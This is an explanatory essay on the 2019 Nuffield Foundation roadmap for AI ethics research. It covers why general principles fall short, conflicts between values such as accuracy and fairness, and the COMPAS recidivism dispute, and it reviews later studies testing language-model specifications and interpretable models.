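# The 2019 Nuffield Foundation Roadmap for Research on AI Ethics

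## What was the 2019 report, and how was it made?

In February 2019 the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, published *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, a report subtitled "a roadmap for research". Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave, all of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, wrote it. They surveyed what academics, governments, companies and journalists had written about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), looked for what was missing, and set out the research that should come next. They wrote for people who plan, fund or carry out such research, or who work on policy.

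The authors found three gaps: unclear concepts, neglected conflicts between values, and thin evidence. They turned each gap into a task for researchers.

The concepts were ambiguous because people used one word for several things. A statistician calls a sample biased when it misrepresents the population, while a lawyer or social psychologist usually uses "bias" to mean prejudice against a group. A dataset can therefore be unbiased in the statistician's sense and still encode prejudice. The report recommended that researchers map how different disciplines, cultures and groups use such terms, build agreement where they could, and mark the differences clearly where they could not.

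Conflicts between values, which the report calls tensions, had received little attention. A medical application might save lives by using personal data in ways that threaten privacy, and someone who endorses both benefit and privacy still has to choose between them. The task here was to find such tensions in concrete cases and work out how to resolve them. The authors identified four to start with.

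The third task was to build a better evidence base on the technology and on public opinion, because little evidence existed on either. More needed to be known about what the technology can do, who uses it, and with what effect. For instance, people who worried about biased algorithms often assumed that the human decision-makers being replaced were less biased, and rarely compared the two systematically. On public opinion, many writers called for explanations of automated decisions, but hardly anyone had asked which people want which explanations, and when.

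### The report's terms

The report uses the term "ADA-based technologies" for algorithms, data and AI, because the three overlap too much to treat separately. It defines all three very broadly. An algorithm is mostly taken to mean a procedure that a computer carries out to automate reasoning or decisions. Data is encoded information about something, such as a person or an event. AI is any technology that performs tasks people might consider intelligent, and the authors accept that ideas of what counts as intelligent will change. They argue that two features of these technologies make their ethical and social effects a concern. First, people can easily put the technologies to new uses. For example, image recognition that finds tumours can also be used for mass surveillance. Second, the underlying abilities, such as processing information, aren't specific to any field, so the same technique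 may carry quite different risks in a hospital and in a court.

They also chose the word "implications" over "risks" or "challenges" to include the good that the technologies might do. The choice matters later, because most of the tensions they describe are between a benefit of technology and something the technology endangers.

The report defines values as goals and ideals that people endorse thoughtfully and defend to one another. It distinguishes them from mere desires and from the preferences that economists infer from what people do in a market. For example, someone who clicks "accept" on every request for data may still value privacy. The report uses "publics" to mean the different groups in society, each with its own perspective and often its own expertise. It avoids "the public" because that term tends to stand for the dominant view, and "lay public" because many groups outside the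 sciences have relevant knowledge.

### The principles of 2017 and 2018

The report appeared amid a rush to write principles, which are short, general statements of how people should develop and use AI. Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) reports that at least 84 initiatives had issued such statements by June 2019. According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), which relies on a review by Corrêa and colleagues, publication peaked around 2018, shortly before the report appeared, and then fell sharply.

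*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper to the report, begins its chronology with the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The 23 principles grew out of a conference on beneficial AI, and several thousand people signed them, including about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers. Some concern present systems: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Others concern machines far more capable than people, which developers should build only for the benefit of all humanity.

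More lists followed within months. The Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional society, issued seven principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability at about the same time, and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published guidelines in February 2017. A draft of the Montréal Declaration came in November. The version reviewed in the report has ten principles, including solidarity, prudence and sustainable development. In December the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, released general principles covering human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and misuse. The Partnership on AI, whose members included many of the most prominent technology companies, published its "tenets" in 2018, and Google published its principles that June.

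In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, suggested five principles for a code that all sectors could adopt. One is that AI "should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness", and another is that AI should not be given the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. The UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) gives the full wording.

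Nearly all the lists of principles endorsed the common good, the avoidance of harm, and respect for fairness, privacy and autonomy. In the companion paper, Whittlestone and colleagues welcome this agreement but doubt how much it proves, because the groups may have reached it independently or may have read the same papers and built on one another's work. Their larger complaint is that principles this general seldom help anyone decide what to do in a hard case.

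### Why the Nuffield Foundation commissioned it

William Morris, Lord Nuffield, the founder of Morris Motors, set up the Nuffield Foundation in 1943. It funds research on education, welfare and justice, and had some experience with the ethics of new technology, having established the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in 1991. In its strategy for 2017 to 2022, it announced plans for a "Convention on Data Ethics", a deliberative body to bring together academics, policymakers and business. The foundation was already concerned about terminology, and shared the view of the Royal Society and the British Academy that the meanings of privacy, consent and ownership were changing and that people increasingly contested them.

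The plan became the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body for research and public deliberation on data and AI, which the Nuffield Foundation announced on 27 March 2018. The foundation committed £5 million over five years. techUK (2018), a trade association for technology companies and one of the partners, welcomed the institute the next day. At the time, newspapers were giving heavy coverage to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data, and a self-driving car had just killed a pedestrian for the first time. Colette Bowe, a trustee of the foundation, complained that public scrutiny often came only after something had gone wrong.

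The Cambridge project was meant to help set the agenda for a new institute. In the brief, *Overview of the major ethical issues arising from data, algorithms and AI*, the Nuffield Foundation said that researchers in several fields were studying parts of the problem, but too little work mapped the whole range of questions and how they connect. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in its own description of the project, called existing efforts praiseworthy but "unsystematic and often vague". Tim Gardam, the foundation's chief executive, wrote in his foreword to the report that he hoped it would prompt research proposals the foundation could fund.

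It is hard to tell how much the findings surprised the report's funders. *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2018 prospectus, had already noted that terms such as privacy, bias and fairness may mean different things to different groups. It also raised the question of whether norms and principles would be enough or whether trade-offs were unavoidable. These points are close to two of the report's three findings. The prospectus and the Cambridge project date from roughly the same period, so either could have influenced the other. At least six of the thirteen reviewers whom the authors thank had a role at the foundation or in setting up the institute, including Gardam and Alan Wilson, the institute's executive chair. However, the foundation stated that the views were the authors' own.

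### How the authors carried out the review

Whittlestone and colleagues read over 100 academic papers from computer science, philosophy, law, the social sciences and human-machine interaction. They also read 20 policy documents, over 25 popular books and news and media articles, and several reports on public engagement. In the introduction, they describe the policy documents as coming from "several continents". In an appendix, they claim to include at least one from each of the seven continents, which is less plausible because it would require one from Antarctica. They also held three workshops, each with at least twenty experts from different fields, and a series of smaller discussions among five to ten people.

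For computer science, the authors looked at papers from 2017 in leading venues for AI, machine learning and data mining, including six conferences and ten journals. In most of these venues, less than 1% of the papers dealt directly with the ethical or social effects of the technology. The authors connect this with a "culture of disengagement", in which engineers generally see such questions as somebody else's job.

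The figure is rough. The authors give no count for any single venue, and they do not explain how closely a paper had to relate to the subject to be counted. They also left out the specialist meetings where interested computer scientists were most likely to present, such as FAT/ML, on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which they mention separately as a sign of growing interest. The figure does support the narrower claim that ethics was still a very small concern in the mainstream of the field in 2017.

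Other disciplines also had gaps. Most of the philosophy papers in the sample were about whether advanced machines that might exist one day could make moral decisions or have moral status. Philosophers who studied current technology usually did so under the headings of "information ethics" or "computer ethics", which had a low profile within philosophy. Computer scientists who took up ethics preferred problems they could state in technical terms. Legal scholars did the most to distinguish the meanings of words like "privacy" and "fairness". Popular books focused on superintelligence and the future of work, while recent journalism had shifted to bias and personal data. This division of labour partly explains the confusion over concepts, because philosophers, who had the most practice in analysing them, were mostly studying hypothetical future machines.

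The authors consulted experts in the workshops and relied on surveys and dialogues run by other organisations for everyone else's opinions. In one of these, by the polling company Ipsos MORI and the Royal Society, only 9% of the people surveyed had heard of machine learning. The report's account of what different publics think therefore rests on limited evidence, which its authors wanted researchers to expand.

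### Limits and disclosed ties

The roadmap is limited in four ways. It draws on literature in English. It covers short- to medium-term issues, those already present or emerging, and leaves the longer-term challenges of advanced AI to other groups, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It concentrates on priorities for research rather than on what regulators should do, though it urges others to study regulation. It also excludes solutions that would require radical political or technological change.

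The restriction to English was probably the most serious limitation. The Roadmap stresses that concepts such as privacy differ between cultures and acknowledges that Western countries and traditions dominate the international debate, but a review of English-language work can only show those differences at second hand. In recognition of this problem, it recommends translating important documents into and out of English. The decision to exclude radical change has a subtler effect. Whether two values really conflict can depend on which arrangements a person is willing to change, and the Roadmap treated the largest ones as fixed from the start.

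In four footnotes they also disclose ties to the principles under review. Some of them had attended the Asilomar conference and helped to develop its principles, some had taken part in the IEEE's initiative, and some had given evidence to the Lords committee. Their research centre was a member of the Partnership on AI. The passage on formulating principles presents five sets as leading examples, and they or their centre had a connection with all but Google's. Some of these connections are minor, since academics routinely give evidence to parliamentary committees. Still, some of them had helped to write the kind of document they were assessing, which gave them direct knowledge of how such lists come about. It may also have softened their tone, as they call principles "a valuable part of any applied ethics" before they criticise them.

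### The companion paper

Whittlestone, Nyrup, Alexandrova and Cave, without Dihal, presented the companion paper at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Honolulu in late January 2019, a few weeks before the report came out. They wrote it as part of the same Nuffield project, and it contains the same four tensions in a different order.

The authors make their full case against relying on principles in the six-page companion paper, drawing on a long-running dispute in medical ethics. In the report they spend less than two pages on principles and refer readers to the paper for the rest of the argument, which leaves more room for concepts, tensions and evidence. The foundation's publicity blurred this division. Its press release was headed *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*, which describes the companion paper better than the report, a research agenda of nearly sixty pages.

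## Why did the authors think ethical principles were not enough?

The authors saw several uses for principles and never argued against having them. In the companion paper, Whittlestone and colleagues write that a short list reduces a complicated subject to a few points that people from different fields can understand and agree on. Those points may then have more influence on an institution's decisions, and professional bodies and legislators can build codes, standards and laws on them. The report adds that people can use principles informally to hold companies to account.

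The authors gave three reasons why lists of ethical principles seldom settle hard cases. People understand the key terms differently, the principles are too general, and they conflict with one another when applied.

### Key terms mean different things to different people

When critics complain that an algorithm lacks transparency, they may mean that a company refuses to share it. They may also mean that the model is too complex for anyone to understand, or that only people with scientific training can understand it. Publishing the code would solve the first problem but do little to make the model easier to understand.

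Fairness is harder still. In the report, Whittlestone and colleagues consider an algorithm that makes healthcare decisions, and ask what it would take for it to be fair to all patients. Political philosophers have defended several answers. Suppose that a hospital has to choose between three algorithms, and that its patients fall into two groups of equal size. These invented figures give the share of each group that gets a good outcome:

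| Algorithm | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| B | 85% | 75% | 80% | 10 points |
| C | 98% | 68% | 83% | 30 points |

An egalitarian, who wants outcomes to be as equal as possible, will choose A. Someone who wants to do the best for the worst-off group will choose B, because that group gets 75% under B, 70% under A and 68% under C. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest overall benefit, will choose C. All three can sincerely claim to be following the instruction "be fair". Each choice has a drawback: A leaves both groups worse off than B does, B's average is three points lower than C's, and C leaves the second group seven points worse off than B does.

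On a fourth view, a disadvantage is unfair if it comes from bad luck, but not if it comes from a person's own free choices. The hospital couldn't then choose from the figures alone, because it would also need to know why the second group does worse and to decide whether smoking or obesity, for instance, is a free choice.

The instruction to "be fair" does rule out some algorithms. One that helped 65% of the first group and 60% of the second would do worse than A on equality, on the position of the worst-off and on the average, so supporters of all three standards would reject it. But the instruction doesn't settle the choice between A, B and C.

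Better definitions would only partly help. Libertarians tend to prefer the view based on free choice, while social democrats tend to prefer one based on distribution, and the report attributes this to a real disagreement about what justice requires. Analysis can show that people disagree in this way rather than misunderstand each other, but they then need a political process that they accept as legitimate even when they dislike its decisions.

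### Principles are too general to guide action

The companion paper gives the example of the lists' shared commitment to "social good" or "the benefit of humanity". These phrases commit people to almost nothing, because supporters of rival ideologies can all claim to be benefiting humanity. A general principle can still work as a checklist item that reminds a developer to think about, for example, privacy, but the developer then has to work out what privacy requires.

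The authors do give an example of a principle that guides action. In the year before the report, many research groups and individual researchers publicly pledged not to help develop autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. This pledge is specific enough for others to hold the signatories to it. However, it covers only one sector, and it has many dissenters, because a principle that rules something out will lose the support of people who want to do it.

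Writers of guidelines still face this trade-off. Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, contrasts the European Union's general guidelines for trustworthy AI with narrower documents such as Microsoft's principles on facial recognition. The narrower documents give developers clearer guidance but may go out of date sooner as the technology changes.

### Principles conflict when people apply them

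The House of Lords committee that proposed five principles in 2018 also held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life "unless it can generate a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. In the companion paper, Whittlestone and colleagues raise the example of medical algorithms that can diagnose some conditions more accurately than doctors but can't necessarily explain their results in full. The committee's rule would forbid such a system even if it would save lives and all its users knew its limits and still wanted it.

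The study that the authors cite for these algorithms concerns prognosis, not diagnosis, in patients with chronic disorders of consciousness, but the argument doesn't depend on the particular system. It does depend on what counts as "full and satisfactory", as they acknowledge. If a brief summary of the main factors is enough, the conflict may disappear. The committee could therefore avoid the conflict by keeping its wording vague, but then a hospital couldn't tell from the rule whether it may use the system. Making a principle more specific is the natural way to fix one that is too general, but doing so tends to reveal its conflicts.

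The authors feared that if such conflicts were ignored, standards might be impossible to meet, or a regulation that protects one value might damage another. They found little help in the existing lists. The Montréal Declaration, for instance, requires people to interpret its principles consistently so that no conflict arises, but the authors found it unclear how anyone could do this. The companion paper concludes that a list of principles can give the impression that people have already debated how to develop AI, when they have only postponed the debate.

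### How deep was the agreement?

If a shared word can hide a disagreement, the overlap between the lists is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The authors themselves, however, questioned how the agreement came about. They called it "deep" if the groups had reached it independently and "shallow" if the groups had borrowed from one another, and they left open which it was. This question is separate from ambiguity, because groups could independently choose the word "fairness" and still mean different things by it.

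Later in 2019, Mittelstadt went further and argued that the compromises reached by then reflected no meaningful consensus on a practical direction for AI.

Later evidence suggests that the agreement was also less broad than it looked. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019: 14 from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private organisations, mostly companies. Privacy appeared in more than 80% of the documents in each group. Explainability appeared in 93% of the public documents and 86% of the expert ones, but in only half of the private ones. Freedom appeared in 71% of the public documents, 64% of the expert ones and none of the private ones. This overstates the difference, since five of the private documents endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom. Rudschies and colleagues say they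 can only guess at the reasons, but they suspect that companies favour principles for which laws or technical fixes already exist.

They also looked at four earlier reviews that had tried to identify a common core of principles. Only one principle, justice and fairness, was on all four lists. So the best-supported principle in the field still leaves the hospital choosing between A, B and C. However, counting mentions can't show whether the groups reached their views independently, so the question raised in the companion paper remains unanswered.

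### The comparison with medical ethics

The authors drew on a dispute in medical ethics about four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. The comparison is close because Josh Cowls and Luciano Floridi had proposed in 2018 that most of the lists of AI principles could be reduced to the same four plus "explicability".

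Beauchamp and Childress did not expect the four principles to settle cases by themselves. In their approach, called principlism, people have to specify what each principle requires in a given situation and balance the ones that conflict. "Respect autonomy" might become a rule about what a surgeon must tell a patient before an operation, and the surgeon may have to set that rule aside when the patient is unconscious and bleeding.

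Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked this approach in 1990. They pointed out that the principle of justice doesn't explain what is just, so people fall back on their own views, and the shared vocabulary hides how those views differ. They thought it better to state the disagreements openly. Other critics wanted to ignore principles and look only at the details of each case. A more moderate group wanted to use principles alongside "paradigm" cases, which are clear examples that people can compare with a new case.

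Whittlestone and colleagues accept much of Clouser and Gert's criticism but keep the principles, so their position is closer to Beauchamp and Childress's. In effect, they ask people working on AI ethics to specify and balance principles, as principlism has always required.

Ambiguity, generality and conflict between principles are also problems in medicine, yet its four principles became part of medical training and health policy. These three problems therefore can't fully explain why principles would fail in AI.

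### Two replies

Mittelstadt's explanation is that medicine has institutions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of keeping patients healthy and have a duty to promote the patient's interests, while developers in private companies answer to shareholders. Doctors also inherit long-standing norms of good practice. Ethics committees and professional boards turn principles into working rules, and a doctor who breaks those rules can lose the licence to practise. Software engineers in most countries don't need a licence, so they can keep working even if a professional body expels them.

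Mittelstadt also cites evidence that codes of ethics do little on their own. One study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of codes in various professions found an effect only where organisations made the code part of their culture and enforced it.

This reply extends the authors' argument more than it rebuts it, since Mittelstadt agrees that the principles are vague and their terms contested. But it suggests that their remedy is incomplete. Even if researchers work out how to weigh accuracy against explanation, a company can ignore the answer if following it would be expensive. Mittelstadt therefore recommends measures such as licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police.

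The other reply is a defence of principles. Yilma links Seger (2022) with the view that principles can foster a culture of responsibility among developers. The first part of Seger's two-part defence is that principles are a starting point for writing detailed rules. This doesn't contradict the authors' view, since they also called principles a starting point.

The second part, about professional culture, does add something. Medicine once ran largely on the assumption that "doctor knows best", and the principle of respect for autonomy helped to change this. A doctor who has absorbed that principle will try to make sure that patients understand their treatment, while one who hasn't may do the minimum needed for a valid consent form. So a principle can improve a decision even when it is too general to dictate it, which weakens the authors' second step. It doesn't affect the third, because a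 developer who cares about both accurate diagnosis and explanation still has to decide whether to release an accurate system whose diagnoses can't be explained. Seger also accepts that principles need explicit rules and regulation as well, and so agrees with the authors that principles are not enough.

### Recent tests on AI models

In 2019 the authors supported their claim with examples. Researchers can now test it on a larger scale, because AI companies write sets of principles, called "constitutions" or "model specs", and train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to follow them. The most direct test cites neither the report nor the companion paper, so it is evidence about the claim but not evidence of the report's influence.

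In that test, reported in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. The researchers put more than 300,000 requests to twelve models from four companies and scored how far each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases.

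Different companies train their models on different rules, so this divergence is weak evidence about any one company's rules. Better evidence comes from five OpenAI models that share a published specification. Three AI models, including one of the five, judged whether the answers complied with it. All five models broke the rules in 9.7% of the scenarios where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where their answers were most alike. Some of these scenarios seem to have had no compliant answer. For example, the specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid causing harm. If someone asked for risky information that had a legitimate research use, a model would break one rule by answering and the other by refusing.

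The study also supports the authors' other two steps:

- **Ambiguity:** The three judges often disagreed about what the rules meant. They scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One case was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge passed it because it contained nothing false, and another failed it because of the omissions.
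- **Generality:** When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five models refused to explain how to make firearms. Some went on to suggest other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but the judges rated all the answers as equally compliant.

However, all five models passed in 76% of a random sample of scenarios, even though the researchers had designed every scenario to create a conflict. Two values can conflict even when the rules allow an answer. A failure by all five models also doesn't prove that the rules contradict each other, since the models may all have answered badly.

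In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles conflict in data that was not designed to test for conflict. They used two collections of paired chatbot answers in which people had marked the better one, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which answer fitted each of 21 principles better. In 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either the relevant principles agreed or no principle favoured either answer.

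Even when the principles agreed, people chose against them in roughly 14% to 29% of cases, depending on the collection and on what people were asked to judge. Some of these may be GPT-4o's errors. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take judgement.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, concludes from these results that where principles conflict or give no guidance, the person labelling the answers has to make a judgement that nobody can recover from the label afterwards. This is close to the companion paper's point about postponed debate. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes measuring how much the written principles leave out by keeping them fixed and changing only the method of combining them, for example from a majority vote to a ranking. If the decisions change, the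 principles alone did not determine them.

More detailed drafting can close part of the gap. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) questions what a developer has told a model by telling it to be "just", and recommends adding human decisions on a wide range of cases. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tried something similar at the technology company Cisco. They replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents that specified how to label borderline cases, including one on harassment of over 300 lines. Models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations when using the short definitions. With the long ones, most of the leading models disagreed on fewer than 3, and the largest reduction in disagreement was 57-fold.

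This supports the authors' view that specific rules guide action better than general ones, though it doesn't test what happens when principles conflict. The consistency also depended on people settling the contested questions first. Cisco's existing documents contradicted one another on whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, so the team debated it and wrote a ruling. The models could then apply that ruling consistently, even if it was wrong.

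## How did the report propose to handle conflicts between values?

Whittlestone and colleagues proposed that researchers look for tensions in particular uses of technology and work out what kind of conflict each one is before anyone decides whether to accept a trade-off, wait, or look for a way to serve both values. They began with four tensions they considered central to the debates of the time.

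### The four central tensions

Accuracy can conflict with fairness when institutions use predictions about people to decide how to treat them. In the report's illustration, a court system adopts an algorithm that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. It is highly accurate on average, but among people who don't reoffend, it rates black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company that produced the algorithm keeps its workings secret, so defendants can hardly challenge the result.

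Personalisation can undermine solidarity. If an insurer could forecast each customer's medical, educational and care needs precisely enough to tailor individual plans, people with few needs might stop supporting public services. People share risks partly because nobody knows who will fall ill or lose a job, and good enough forecasts would remove that uncertainty.

Improving services can reduce people's informational autonomy, or control over information about themselves. For example, a hospital short of money might give a company its patients' scans and medical histories in return for software that improves diagnosis. Nobody can predict how the company will use the data later, so it is hard to ensure that patients give meaningful consent. The companion paper mentions a real case of this kind, in which Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital on the early diagnosis of kidney injury.

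Convenience can get in the way of self-actualisation, which is people's ability to pursue their own life plans thoughtfully. For example, an automated assistant translates languages, answers scientific questions and produces art on request. Its users have access to far more of human culture, but they no longer practise the skills behind it, and the variety of that culture shrinks to a set of popular options.

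The authors expected other people to find more tensions, and suggested three questions to help:

- **Who wins and who loses?** An algorithm may improve healthcare overall but worsen it for a minority on whom there is little data.
- **Does a short-term benefit have a long-term cost?** Faster innovation helps people alive today, but may leave too little time to make advanced systems safe.
- **Does something that is good for an individual cause harm collectively?** An algorithm might advise individual patients against vaccination, with serious effects on global health if many people followed the advice.

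### Three kinds of dilemma

In a true dilemma, any action that serves one value damages the other, so someone has to decide which value comes first. The report's example is Antigone, the heroine of a Greek tragedy, who can't both bury her brother and obey the king.

A dilemma in practice exists only because of current limits on technology, time or resources. An institution can use the technology now and accept a trade-off, or hold it back while researchers look for a way to serve both values. It can also combine the two, for example by using the technology only where the conflict is mild. Holding the technology back means people go without its benefits in the meantime.

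In a false dilemma, people overlook an option that would serve both values. For example, a company that hasn't studied other ways to reach its goals may claim it has to sacrifice privacy.

The companion paper has only two categories of conflict. In a strict trade-off, nobody can get more of one value without giving up some of the other. A contingent tension results from current technological or social constraints.

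### Why not add up the costs and benefits?

Governments and companies often settle trade-offs with cost-benefit analysis. They convert every cost and benefit to one scale, such as money or well-being, and go ahead if the benefits outweigh the costs. Whittlestone and colleagues thought this could provide useful data but warned against relying on it alone. They argued that values are too vague to quantify, that numbers can hide controversial judgements, and that putting a price on something can change people's attitude to it.

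Risk scores for defendants can hide a value judgement. A court may release someone who goes on to commit a crime, or detain someone who wouldn't have. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Suppose a stricter cut-off catches one more reoffender for every five extra people it wrongly flags. The change is worth making if the ratio is 15, but not if it is 2.6, so the decision depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly.

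People's own weightings of values also vary with the setting. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. One hiring question offered a range of systems, from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that showed no favouritism but was highly incorrect. Preferences depended heavily on the context, so an analyst couldn't safely assume that people would give up as much accuracy for fairness in prison sentencing as in mortgage decisions. Participants also saw unfair results as a failure of accuracy, which makes it hard to count unfairness and inaccuracy separately. However, the researchers had removed the "no preference" answer after a pilot, and none of the available answers let participants reject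 the trade-off.

The Nuffield Foundation roadmap preferred public deliberation, in which small groups of citizens work through a controversy with the help of experts and moderators. The deliberation should give everyone affected a voice and reach a result that people can defend in public, even if it is imperfect. Any trade-off between values must also respect the rights of those affected, which limits what a majority can impose on a minority.

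### A worked case: predicting who will reoffend

The report's example about defendants draws on a real dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the American news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

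Northpointe rejected this test, arguing that a high score should mean the same thing whatever a defendant's race. COMPAS came close to meeting this standard. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of black defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants.

Both sides had a point, because the two tests are incompatible when the groups reoffend at different rates. Chouldechova proves this with one equation, which holds for any group:

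FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but get flagged anyway.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.

Northpointe wanted PPV to be equal across groups, while ProPublica's complaint was that FPR and FNR were unequal. Suppose that a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, but that 50% of one group reoffend and 30% of the other:

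| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

With a PPV of 0.6, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. The first group has more reoffenders to flag, so it also gets more wrong flags, spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

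Making the error rates equal would violate Northpointe's standard. If the score wrongly flagged 30% of non-reoffenders and missed 30% of reoffenders in both groups, flagged people would have a 70% chance of reoffending in the first group but only 50% in the second.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova's argument requires only that the groups reoffend at different rates.

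The conflict here is therefore between two measures of fairness, whereas the report places it between accuracy and fairness. The report cites the mathematical result in the same chapter but doesn't use it in the illustration. The hypothetical algorithm in the illustration is also highly accurate, whereas COMPAS put a random pair of defendants in the right order of risk only about 64% of the time. Northpointe itself cited 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

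As long as the groups' reoffending rates differ and the score makes mistakes, a court that uses the score faces a true dilemma. Which measure of fairness the court should prefer depends partly on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and low-risk ones the minimum. If the two sentences differ by two years, the error rates ProPublica found imply that black defendants who wouldn't reoffend serve about five months longer, on average, than white defendants who wouldn't. If a high score brought help instead of punishment, the main worry would be the white reoffenders whom the score missed.

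The court could also stop using the score, or the government could try to reduce the difference in reoffending. Part of that difference may come from the measurement, because ProPublica counted new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on defendants' behavior.

### Does accuracy really cost explainability or fairness?

The defendants in the report's illustration also can't find out how the algorithm works. Whittlestone and colleagues regarded the tension between accuracy and transparency as a dilemma in practice. The most accurate models tend to be complicated, but it is an empirical question how much accuracy people have to give up for a model they can understand.

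Replacing COMPAS with an interpretable model seems to sacrifice no accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpretable models helped people find errors in the data and so make better predictions.

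Recent tests mostly support this for data that fits in a table, such as criminal records or loan applications:

- *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes models that show how much weight each known example had in a prediction. Across 55 datasets, their accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable model without this feature. They are still much harder to follow than three rules, because a complex network works out which examples are similar.
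- *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched standard "black box" models on some datasets and fell slightly behind on others.
- *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and identifies a different cost. Methods that search for especially simple models take significantly longer to train.

These results don't cover images, where Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define. In the report's hypothetical example, a health department is deciding how interpretable the software that reads medical scans should be, so it might still face a real trade-off.

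The evidence on fairness depends more on the measure. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places. One offered mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas. The others concerned housing inspections in San Jose, pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and crowdfunding for American schools. The original models found a much larger share of those in need in some groups than in others. The researchers then set a different cut-off for each group, so that each programme reached the same share of those in need in every group without helping more in total. The proportion of those selected who were in need changed by no more than one percentage point.

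The largest recent study, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It examined 26 million property sales in the United States, where local officials estimate the value of homes to tax them. The officials tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much. Giving a simple model more information about each property improved both accuracy and fairness in 907 of the 908 counties with significant changes. Adding census data to existing valuations improved both in 229 of 238 such counties, and the other nine showed a trade-off.

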